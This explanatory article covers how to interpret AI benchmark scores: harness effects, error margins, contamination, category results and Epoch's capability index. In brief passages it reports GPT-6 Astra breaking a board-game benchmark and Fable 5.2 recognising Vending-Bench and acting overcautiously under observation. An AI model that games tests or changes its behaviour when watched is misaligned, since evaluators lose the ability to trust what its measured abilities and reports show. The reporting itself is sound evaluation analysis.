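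OpenAI reasonably objects to relying on the Standard figure alone, because its own products retain reasoning and condense long conversations, which makes the Provider Adapter closer to what its customers use. A minimal interface may also favour models that write good notes. ARC Prize replies that a future general AI should be able to solve the games under minimal conditions, and that only a shared interface allows a like-for-like comparison. It now plans to publish both scores. The 99.9% is good evidence of what Astra can do with its maker's memory features, and a reader could compare it with the score of another model that also used its own developer's features.

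A harness tailored to one task is a more serious problem. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6, tested with a hand-crafted harness, scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Much of the skill behind the first result came from whoever wrote the harness. The Provider Adapter's memory features aren't tied to any one game, so this criticism doesn't apply to them.

The harness often affects scores on other tests of long tasks too. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the harness shifted scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model. Epoch's own scores on that benchmark rose significantly when it upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits on 12 February 2026. Its default chart now leaves out the older results, but a downloaded table may mix old and new ones.

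How testers access a model can matter as much as the harness. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, claims that scores on one test differ by 23 points depending on which programming interface the tester uses. Companies that host open models sometimes return empty or cut-off answers, and Epoch found that they handle new models noticeably worse than established ones. One host, Amazon Bedrock, never received the reasoning setting for OpenAI's open model, so the model did equally well at all three levels. Identical scores at "low" and "high" effort are therefore a reason to check the logs, as is a surprisingly weak result from the week a model came out.

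### How much computing, and how many runs

The name of a setting is a poor guide to how much computing a model used. Astra's most expensive run in the Standard harness had reasoning set to "none" and cost nearly twice as much as the run set to "max". Dollars or tokens per task are a better basis for comparison. Epoch AI's Erdős benchmark makes this comparison easy by giving every system the same fixed budget per problem.

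A token limit that is too low makes a model look weaker than it is. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens to answer GPQA Diamond properly, but some hosting companies cut it off before that, which appears in the logs as answers that stop halfway. Epoch allows two million new tokens per problem on SWE-bench Verified and has seen models reach that limit only in odd cases, such as getting stuck in a loop, so a higher limit would probably change little there.

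Extra computing can also buy extra attempts. Some developers report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* gives the usual estimate for a single problem: make n attempts, count the number c that succeed, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all failures. If a model solves a problem in two of ten attempts, its pass@1 is 20% and its pass@5 is 78%. Both figures are honest, but someone who means to ask the model once should go by the first.

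Chance affects every score, and the standard error estimates by how much. For one run on n questions with a success rate of p, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, Epoch AI's 16 runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.55 ± 0.03. The formula gives a standard error of 3.5 percentage points for a single run, so running the test 16 times reduced it only to about 3. Repeated runs average out the luck in a model's answers, but some questions happen to suit the model, and only adding more questions would reduce the error from that.

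If both testers used the full set of questions, the choice of questions affected them equally and can't explain Anthropic's higher figure of 65%. Random variation in the model's answers would typically shift a single run's score by at most 3.5 points. Smaller differences may be due to chance alone. When Epoch varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss on this benchmark, the averages ranged from 74% to 80%, and even that spread wasn't statistically significant.

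Smaller benchmarks have wider margins of error. If a model solves half of the 41 private problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, its score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/41), or 7.8 points. A 95% margin is about twice that, so the model's true success rate on problems of this kind could be anywhere from about 35% to 65%. If two models both score near 50%, one needs a lead of roughly 22 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Comparing them problem by problem is a more sensitive test because both models attempted the same problems.

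The formula is unreliable for success rates near 0% or 100%. For GPT-6 Astra's two solutions out of 68 Erdős problems, it gives a range of −1% to 7%, but a success rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for such cases, gives about 1% to 10%.

Readers should also check what the error bars on a chart mean. Epoch's bars show one standard error, so they cover the true value only about two-thirds of the time. Two models may therefore be equally good even if their bars don't quite overlap.

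### Were the problems public?

Contamination sometimes shows up as success on a problem that should have been nearly impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had judged nearly impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't include. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django, the software being modified, had added such a parameter around version 4.1. An over-strict test fails an original solution and passes a memorised one, so flawed tests and contamination can hide each other.

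OpenAI then tested directly for memorised answers. It gave GPT-5 the description, official fix and tests for each problem, and 15 turns to draw the same details out of three other models. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one task when given a snippet of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash repeated details of a task's description and fix when given only the task's identification number. Because GPT-5 might have given answers away in its questions, another model checked the strongest cases for such leaks.

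This is solid evidence that every model tested had seen at least some of the problems in training. OpenAI also found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but it doesn't say how much this raised their scores. A model that fails to recite an answer may still have learned from it, so failing to recite is weaker evidence that a model hadn't seen a problem than reciting is that it had. OpenAI had some interest in retiring a test on which rivals were doing well, although it reported the same contamination in its own model.

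Another method is to search the training data for passages that match the test. This works well if the tester has the data, but outsiders rarely have more than part of it. Wohnig and colleagues cite audits that found more than 45% overlap on question-answering benchmarks. They also cite an experiment that doesn't require the training data. In it, GPT-4 correctly filled in 57% of the masked answers from MMLU, a set of exam questions, which is well above chance.

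Held-back problems offer a simpler check on other benchmarks, as they do on FrontierMath. *Thoughts on causal isolation of AI evaluation benchmarks* calls this an intuitive solution. But the public and hidden problems have to be equally difficult for their scores to be comparable. Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games and 7.8% officially, which might mean that it had learned something about the public games, or just that they are easier.

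Keeping problems private prevents a model from learning them from the open web, but the questions usually still have to pass through the servers of the company whose model is being tested. The company could in principle recover them from its server logs, though nobody has shown that any company has done so. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) acknowledges some risk of leakage for this reason in the 120 "semi-private" tasks of an earlier ARC-AGI test. A model with web access might also look up an answer during the test. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch cuts off the network and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human fix.

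Wohnig and colleagues point out that secrecy also has a drawback, since it leaves the owner of a private test in sole control of its contents and scoring. They propose replacing some questions in every round and publishing the old ones, so that outsiders could at least inspect past tests. FrontierMath is a good argument for this, because 42% of its problems had errors and all but a few of them were hidden from the public.

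### Epoch's benchmark reviews

Few readers have time to investigate a benchmark themselves. In its newsletter of 8 October 2026, Epoch AI announced Benchmark Reviews, which audits benchmarks and is meant to be a consistent source of information on their quality. It sorts the benchmarks it has reviewed into "verified", "flawed" and "not enough info".

SWE-bench Verified now has the "flawed" label, although Epoch AI earlier estimated its error rate at 5–10% and described that as relatively low. Epoch AI also lists it among the benchmarks that feed its combined index. Including it is defensible, because a test with some impossible problems can still separate strong models from weak ones, but users of the index should know that it is included.

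The labels are a good first step in the version check. They apply to whole benchmarks, so a result on a "verified" one may still come from a single run or an unusual harness. Epoch also creates benchmarks, which an outside reviewer would be better placed to rate. Any rating may need revising as models improve. According to the same newsletter, GPT-6 Astra found a creative way to break Epoch's board-game benchmark when it was only about three months old.

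## What the scores show in each category

The best AI systems have made large gains since 2024 in every category below. On several tests they went from near zero to near full marks in less than two years. Some of the newest figures are for Claude Fable 5.2, which Epoch AI says Anthropic released on 9 November 2026.

The table pairs an early frontier score on each benchmark with the latest one. Only the two ARC-AGI pairs are close to like-for-like comparisons.

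| Benchmark | Launch | First frontier score | Latest score | Months between | Like for like? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | About 5% | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 14 | No: Epoch corrected the problems in between |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Under 5% | 90.4% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) | 16 | Broadly, though spending per task varies |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.37% | 79% (Fable 5.2, November 2026) | 8 | Broadly: neither run used a developer's own memory features |
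| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | Under 10% | 74.2% (Fable 5.2, November 2026) | 22 | No: only the later model had tools |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 33% | 95.5% (Claude Mythos 5, June 2026) | 22 | No: different harnesses, and later models had seen some answers |
| OSWorld | April 2024 | 12% | 85.4% (Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026) | 24 | No: the later score is on a repaired version |
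| OSWorld 2.0 | – | 65.7% (GPT-5.6 Sol, not a launch score) | 72.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | – | No: Sol took nearly twice as long per task |
| UK AI Security Institute's network range | August 2024 (oldest model tested) | 1.7 of 32 steps | 22 of 32 steps (Mythos Preview, April 2026) | 20 | No: the later model had ten times the token budget |

### Mathematics

GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the research-level problems of FrontierMath Tier 4, solving 40 of the 41 private problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the score to 98%.

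Epoch's corrections explain little of the rise in scores. If a third of Tier 4 was unanswerable at launch, in line with Epoch's first estimate for FrontierMath as a whole, a score of 5% on the whole set would be 7.5% on the answerable problems. The errors would have affected high scores more, since even a perfect system could have scored only about 67%.

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, offers a clearer human comparison. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that two Google DeepMind systems reached silver-medal standard in 2024, with 28 points out of 42. Experts had to translate the problems into formal language, and the systems computed for days. A year later, Gemini Deep Think scored 35, an officially certified gold, working in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. The problems were new, so the systems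 couldn't have memorised them. But the comparison is with gifted teenagers, so it is little evidence of how well AI can do research.

Astra's 3% on FrontierMath Erdős is a useful corrective to scores on Tier 4. The people who wrote the Tier 4 problems knew the answers, whereas neither people nor earlier AI systems had managed to solve the Erdős problems. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports its author's understanding that mathematicians see AI's insights so far as the kind people regularly have.

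Results also depend on the budget. The blogger thezvi reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 raised the best Claude score from 21% to 35% on a test of writing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, and that a team of 1,000 agents then finished the whole proof in 30 hours.

### Abstract puzzles

An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. People succeeded in 62% of 13,405 recorded attempts, taking a median of 2.2 minutes, and essentially every task was solved by somebody. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a verified score of 90.4% for Opus 5, which is well above the average for human attempts but not above what the best people can do.

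AI scores fell to almost zero on the games of ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people solved all 135 games without instructions, while the best model scored 0.37%. The scoring exaggerates the gap. For each level, ARC Prize divides the human's number of actions by the AI's and squares the result, so an AI that needs twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that needs four times as many gets 6%. The human baseline is the second-best of ten first-time players, so an ordinary player would often score below 100% too.

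Fable 5.2's 79% is the highest score so far on the Standard harness. A system could get 79% by finishing every level with about 12% more actions than the human, or by matching the human on most levels and failing the rest. The number of games a model finished helps distinguish these cases. When Opus 5 set the previous summer's record of 30%, models had solved only six of the 25 public games, five of them for the first time.

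### Expert knowledge

GPQA's multiple-choice science questions have one of the better human baselines. When researchers built the test in late 2023, experts who had or were working towards PhDs in the subject scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised themselves. The best model at the time scored 39%. OpenAI's o3 reached 87.7% in December 2024, but on Diamond, a selected subset of the questions, so the comparison with those experts is inexact. A speaker in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed* argues that models did not really saturate GPQA until the winter of 2025, two years after its release.

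Humanity's Last Exam covers so many specialities that no single person would make a sensible baseline. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 74.2% for Fable 5.2 with tools, but the launch scores were measured without them. In figures that R&D World (2026) collected from developers, tools added 10.8 points for GPT-5.5, 8.1 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 5.5 for Claude Mythos 5. The fairest comparison therefore uses scores without tools, which rose from under 10% at launch to 59.0% for Mythos 5 in June 2026, 17 months later.

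Safety filters make the independent scores harder to interpret. Artificial Analysis gave the earlier Fable 5 a score of 53%, but *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable refused 9% of the questions. Opus 4.8 answered those instead, so the 53% measures the combined service that a customer gets. If the refusals counted as failures, Fable's own score could be up to nine points lower.

Models still have trouble recognising what they don't know. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that Fable 5 had the top overall score on AA-Omniscience, a factual test from Artificial Analysis, but a hallucination rate of 55%. This means that when it didn't get a question right, it gave a wrong answer more often than it declined to answer.

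### Software

Mythos 5's score of 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test, is suspiciously high. The model failed only about 22 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least about 60 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers had found flawed. Many of these passes more likely came from memorised fixes than from lucky guesses. Margondai and colleagues cite earlier evidence of memorisation. Given only the description of a fault, models find the right file far more often in the benchmark's projects than in others.

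Scores on newer coding tests are further from the maximum. Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2 omits SWE-bench and reports 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, against 32.4% for Fable 5.1 and 45.5% for Opus 5.5, a cheaper Anthropic model. On FrontierSWE v2, Fable 5.2 scores 69.9%. Both sets of results come from Anthropic itself, and the effort settings sometimes differ between models. The results suggest that coding ability was still rising in late 2026, when SWE-bench Verified could no longer show such gains.

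Even in coding, the newest model doesn't score highest on every test. On ProgramBench, thezvi lists 85.6% for Fable 5.2 and 91.2% for Opus 5.5.

### Computer use

OSWorld tests whether a model can complete tasks on a desktop computer, such as editing a spreadsheet, by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. People completed about 72% of the original tasks, while the first models completed 12%. Mythos Preview has since scored 85.4% on OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version of the benchmark.

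OSWorld 2.0 is harder than OSWorld-Verified. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, at roughly 40 minutes per task, and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, at roughly 75 minutes. The seven-point gain doesn't include the time saved, which also matters to anyone waiting for the result. A chart that joined scores from the two tests into one line would show a 13-point fall caused by the harder test.

The scoring rule matters even more on OSWorld 2.1. Fable 5.2 gets 89.3% with partial credit for unfinished tasks and 55% under strict scoring. The 55% is the better guide for someone who wants the whole job done. Its gain over Opus 5.5 is only about two points on either measure.

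### Cybersecurity

The UK AI Security Institute built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover. It tested older and newer models together. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o averaged 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8. With 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged about 16, so the extra tokens alone added about six steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps with 100 million tokens and completed the attack in three of ten attempts. These figures date from April 2026, and later models may well do better. The network had no active defenders, so the results don't show that a model could take over a well-defended company network.

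Developers' own cyber scores are hard to compare across companies. On CyScenarioBench, Anthropic lists 76.3% for Claude Mythos 5.2, 61.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, but says each company's scores come from different tasks, so only the gain between the two Anthropic models is informative. Mythos 5.2 also scored 89.6% at rediscovering known software vulnerabilities, up from 78.3% for Mythos 5.1, but thezvi notes that the newer models' lead shrinks when testers limit how many reports a model may submit. Few users will see this level of performance, because the public Fable 5.2 passes many security questions to a weaker model.

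A controlled test by Epoch AI suggests that such scores aren't just an artefact of artificial tasks. GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It started from published security fixes that hadn't yet reached users. The same approach failed against Chrome.

### Why time to saturation is a weak measure of speed

ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from 0.37% to 79% in eight months, while GPQA took two years to saturate. Progress may have become much faster, but the "months between" column can't show that.

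When designers choose problems that current models fail, as the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam did, scores start near zero whether the models are years from solving the benchmark or nearly there. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3, but its successor, released about three months later, scored 7.8%.

Scores also tend to follow an S-curve. A common model of the relation between ability and score is the logistic function:

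score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(A − D)))

Here A is the system's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and k sets how steeply the score rises as ability passes that difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, uses this kind of curve.

Suppose that k is 1, ability starts four units below the difficulty, and it rises by one unit every two months. The scores at two-month intervals will be 2%, 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The score rises by 3 points in the first two months and by 23 points in the two months before it reaches 50%. This would look like a stall, a breakthrough and then a plateau, although ability improved at the same pace throughout.

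The time a benchmark takes to go from a score of p to a score of q is

months = [ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(p/(1 − p))] / (k × r),

where r is the gain in ability per month. In the example r is 0.5, so going from 5% to 95% takes about 12 months. With k at 0.5 it would take 24. A benchmark has a low k if its problems range from easy to very hard, because models solve them gradually, and a high k if the problems are all about equally hard. So one benchmark can saturate twice as fast as another while AI improves at exactly the same rate.

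ARC-AGI-3 provides a real example. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives three early scores: 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5, Astra and Fable 5.2 later scored 30.2%, 62.7% and 79%. The successive gains were 1.1, 6.3, 22.4, 32.5 and 16.3 percentage points, or 1.3, 1.7, 1.6, 1.4 and 0.8 in log-odds, using the formula above, ln(p/(1 − p)). Astra's gain was the largest in points but only the third largest in log-odds. The comparison is rough because the models came out at uneven intervals and an ARC-AGI-3 score isn't simply a share of correct answers. Still, in log-odds the sudden rise in summer 2026 looks more like a steady climb through the steep part of the curve.

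Not every benchmark's scores fit an S-curve neatly. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted several curves to the frontier scores on five older benchmarks. A logistic curve fitted best for MMLU's exam questions and GPQA Diamond, a straight line for two sets of maths problems, and another S-shaped curve for HumanEval, a programming test. Each fit used only seven to ten points, and the differences between curves were mostly small. An S-curve clearly beat a straight line only on GPQA Diamond. The logistic model is a good reason not to read too much into a steep rise, but there are too few data points here to use it to forecast when a test will saturate.

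Developers also train towards tests that customers and journalists follow. Epoch AI describes an extreme form, "benchmaxxing", in which a company pursues high scores while its models lag at the skills the tests are supposed to measure. A famous benchmark may therefore saturate sooner than an obscure one of equal difficulty. Outsiders rarely know what a company trained on, so they can't correct the scores for this effect. They can instead check whether a model also improved on a similar test that was unknown or new when the company trained it.

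### Where progress is slow or uneven

Fable 5.2 set records on many tests, but thezvi's list also includes several small gains and some losses. On the Legal Agent Benchmark it scored 7.2%, up from 6.4% for the best earlier Claude model, while Astra led with 8.6%. On HealthBench, which covers medical conversations, its length-adjusted score fell from 62% to 60%, but its score on a separate version for professionals rose from 63% to 67%. Its PhysicianBench score fell from 68% to 64%, which Anthropic attributed to noise.

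Strict marking explains part of the low legal scores. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a version of the legal test in which a piece of work has to meet every requirement, and an invented citation brings the score to zero. If each task had 30 independent requirements and a model met each one 92% of the time, the model would pass about 8% of tasks. A model can therefore score 8% with work that is mostly right, though a client might still be unable to use it. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, passed at more than twice Fable 5.2's rate, so legal scores may be about to climb.

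Consistency is a related weakness. On AA-AnalystAgent, which asks questions about real spreadsheets and reports, OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. If the questions were equally hard, that would mean about 91% accuracy on a single attempt. That may be enough for a user who checks every answer, but someone who automates the work would need to plan for the failures.

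Physical tasks lag much further behind. Robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as cited by Margondai and colleagues. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo Sim, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1, one of the largest gains in Anthropic's table. But RoboDojo simulates a two-armed robot, and Anthropic ran the test itself. The gain is good evidence that language models are getting better at directing robots, but only weak evidence of how they would perform in a real kitchen.

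AI models still have odd gaps in tasks that look easy. *AI Benchmarks*, Business Data Solutions' notes on the 2026 AI Index, gives the top model's score for reading analogue clocks as 50.1%. It also gives scores of 33% on questions about Earth observation and below 20% for replicating astrophysics research. These figures predate the models of autumn 2026, so they show how uneven ability was at the time and shouldn't be taken as current limits.

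Models also seem slow to learn from experience. In EBR-bench, a model plays the same long board game repeatedly, and in August 2026 Epoch AI reported that models improved little or not at all from one game to the next. They weren't bad at the game to begin with, so their difficulty is in learning from earlier games.

Fable 5.2 did worse than expected on Vending-Bench, a simulated business. Andon Labs, which runs the test, reports that the model treated many events as possible traps, placed small orders and paid 40% more for its stock. The model recognized the test as Vending-Bench and had read the paper about it. Its low score may reflect its caution under observation as much as its business skill, and the final balance does not show how much each contributed.

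### Are the gains general?

Some observers believe AI is getting better at nearly everything. Others think the gains are mostly limited to tasks with checkable answers, because developers can automatically reward a model when its program runs or its answer to a math problem is correct.

The usual argument for general gains is that benchmark scores are correlated. Krakauer compared eight benchmarks and found that all 28 pairs were positively correlated, with a mean correlation of 0.82. On five benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models. In an earlier analysis that he cites, the figure was 66% for 591 models.

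The correlation between benchmark scores doesn't settle much, because later models are better than earlier ones at almost everything, which would produce a correlation even if developers worked on each skill separately. The eight benchmarks also all have checkable answers, so they don't measure performance on tasks that lack them. Krakauer finds that the common factor weakened after reasoning models arrived in September 2024, explaining 64% of the variation on four benchmarks compared with 92% before. He treats the 64% figure as provisional, and it comes from only four models, so it is weak support for the sceptics.

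Tests on unfamiliar material are more informative. Epoch AI uses puzzles from an undisclosed game, and models have improved at them even though developers probably never trained on that game. On MirrorCode, the program-rebuilding test, models do nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. So they have learned more than the particular tasks they were trained on. But a computer can check the answers on both tests, and Epoch says it is less clear how far the gains extend to work that is harder to verify.

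Fable 5.2's results are rough evidence that AI progress isn't limited to tasks that can be marked automatically. Compared with Opus 5.5, it gained 15.9 points on Terminal-Bench-Science, which covers computer-based research, but lost 5.6 on ProgramBench, so checkable tasks didn't guarantee a gain. On the Remote Labor Index, in which people judge AI's work on real freelance projects, its score nearly doubled from 21.3% to 41.3%.

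One benchmark in Anthropic's table, AA-Briefcase, scores the same kind of office work in two ways. The newer model, Fable 5.2, beat Opus 5.5 by 66.1% to 61.2% when judges used a rubric, a list of specific criteria. In direct comparisons between pieces of work, it was slightly behind, with a rating of 1785 against 1800 on Elo, the system used in chess. A 15-point deficit means winning about 48% of the time. One pair of models can't establish a pattern, but the result fits a weaker version of the sceptics' claim, in which gains do reach open-ended work but rubric scores overstate them.

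## Combining many benchmarks into one scale

No single benchmark can show how far AI has come since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The best models now get nearly everything right on the exams that were hard for GPT-4, and GPT-4 would have scored close to zero on today's hard tests. Comparing them requires results from the models released in between, which took some of the old tests and some of the new ones.

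AI models tested on different benchmarks are hard to compare, as are pupils who sit different exams. Item Response Theory, a statistical method from educational testing, addresses this by estimating each pupil's ability and each exam's difficulty together. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Item Response Theory is one of two statistical frameworks behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

### From capability to score

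*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the December 2025 paper that set out the method, assumes that scores follow this formula:

expected score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

This is the logistic curve described earlier, where C is the model's capability, and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

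On a benchmark with a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 1.5, models with capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 should score 50%, 82% and 95%. The first extra unit of capability adds 32 percentage points, the second adds 13, and a third would add less than 4.

Slopes differ considerably between benchmarks. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale, but Epoch AI puts their slopes at 0.08 and 0.21. To raise its score from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating two models near that difficulty, while WeirdML is useful over a much wider range.

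### Linking models that share no test

Suppose three models, P, Q and R, took two tests between them. Both tests have a slope of 1.5, and the easier one has a difficulty of 1.

| Model | Easier test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | Not taken |
| Q | 82% | 18% |
| R | Not taken | 50% |

Rearranging the formula gives a model's capability from its score s:

C = D + ln(s / (1 − s)) / α

On the easier test, P's capability comes out at 1 and Q's at 2. Q got only 18% on the harder test, so that test must have a difficulty of about 3. R got 50% on it, so R's capability is also about 3. R is two units ahead of P, although they never took the same test. The formula also predicts that P would get 5% on the harder test and R would get 95% on the easier one. Anyone with access to the models could check these predictions.

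The estimates of the harder test's difficulty and R's capability both depend on Q. If a poor harness had cut Q's score on the easier test to 75%, Q's estimated capability would fall from 2 to 1.73. The harder test's difficulty and R's capability would fall by the same 0.27, even though R's result hadn't changed. When many models and tests link the two ends of the scale, one bad result distorts the estimates less.

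The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The researchers chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the sum of squared errors between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on large values. They used no data on release dates or computing power, so the rise in capability over time comes from the scores themselves.

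The benchmark scores determine the relative distances between models and benchmarks, but someone has to choose the zero point and the size of a unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them while halving the slopes. The paper gives WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the ECI, Epoch instead set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those models are 0.84 units apart in the paper, so one of its units equals about 24 ECI points.

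### What goes into the index

Epoch adjusts the scores before fitting the curves. On a multiple-choice test, a model that knows nothing still gets some answers right, and on a test with faulty problems, a perfect model still loses marks. Epoch AI stretches the scores so that guessing counts as 0% and the highest achievable score counts as 100%:

adjusted score = (score − guessing score) / (highest possible score − guessing score)

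After adjusting for guessing, a score of 55% on a test with four options per question becomes 40%. The old version of FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 had an error rate of 43%, so the highest possible score was 57%. Dividing by that maximum turns a score of 30% into 53%. If a model has scores on both the old and the corrected version, Epoch uses only the corrected one.

A model now needs four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify, whereas in September 2026 any four scores were enough. The new rule is better because near the ends of the curve, models with a wide range of capabilities get almost the same score. Four scores of 99% would show that a model was good at easy tests, but not how capable it was. Once a model qualifies, all its scores count, including the extreme ones.

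Epoch takes the best result across a model's settings only when the versions share a name and release date. Later versions of GPT-4o, for example, have separate entries.

An ECI score is easier to understand next to test results. In an earlier edition of the index, Epoch AI gave GPT-5 mini a score of 142 at medium effort. The same model got 78% on practice problems for an American school mathematics contest and 19% on FrontierMath.

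### The Bayesian revision

On 4 November 2026, Epoch changed how it calculates the index. Epoch AI's *Publications* credits the change to Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry and lists two benefits, better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models.

The paper's method finds the single set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fits the scores. The Bayesian version starts with a wide range of possible values and uses the scores to work out which are plausible. It produces thousands of such sets, all reasonably consistent with the data. Epoch AI now reports a model's average capability across these sets as its ECI, with a 90% interval that leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of values.

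The revision also changes how much each score counts. Least squares treats a five-point error the same everywhere on the curve. The new model expects errors to shrink near 0% and 100%, according to this formula:

standard deviation = 2s√(μ(1 − μ))

Here μ is the expected score and s is the standard deviation of the benchmark's noise at an expected score of 50%. If s is 10 percentage points, the standard deviation falls to 4.4 points at an expected score of 95%, so a five-point miss is more informative there than at 50%. Each benchmark has its own estimate of s, so noisier benchmarks have less influence on the index.

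Comparing two models directly can show which is probably better even when their intervals overlap, because the errors in their scores are related. In Epoch AI's table from early September, before the revision, Claude Fable 5's interval was 159.3 to 165.8 and GPT-5.5 Pro's was 159.0 to 164.9. Part of this uncertainty is shared. If the hardest benchmarks are harder than Epoch thinks, both models' scores should rise together. With the Bayesian version, Epoch can check which model is ahead in each plausible set of values. If Fable 5 led in 2,800 of 4,000 sets, the estimated probability that it was better would be 70%.

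Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no intervals because Epoch fixes their values, though their abilities are uncertain too. Every other interval describes a model's position relative to those two, so it includes the uncertainty about them. The intervals also depend on the assumption that one number is a suitable description of a model, and they can't account for an error that affects every benchmark in the same way.

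### Frontier values, and which of them moved

The table lists some of the models that held the record. All the values come from the September table except the last, 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which comes from reports in November.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
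| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | – |

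Epoch revised its method between the estimates of 162.5 and 174, so some of Anthropic's 11.5-point gain over five months may come from the revision. Both versions fix the scale at 130 and 150. Fable 5.2 is 24 points above the higher of these, and a change of method could easily stretch or compress that part of the scale. Looking up both models in the same edition of the index would show how much of the gain remains.

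New results can also change the value of a model that nobody has retested, because Epoch AI fits all the data together. For instance, if strong models do unexpectedly badly on a benchmark, its estimated difficulty rises, and so do the values of older models tested on it.

Converting the paper's capabilities to ECI points shows how much difference this made in the nine months or so before the revision:

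| Model | Paper, December 2025 (converted) | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 125.0 | 126.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | 136.7 | 137.6 |
| o1-mini | 138.3 | 136.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 140.7 | 143.0 |
| o1 | 141.2 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 146.7 | 147.1 |

The paper lists 15 notable models besides the two fixed ones. Ten of their scores changed by less than a point, and the largest change was 2.3 points, for Claude Opus 4. The scores were broadly stable, but some closely ranked models switched places. The paper ranked o1-mini ahead of GPT-4.5, but by September o1-mini was behind.

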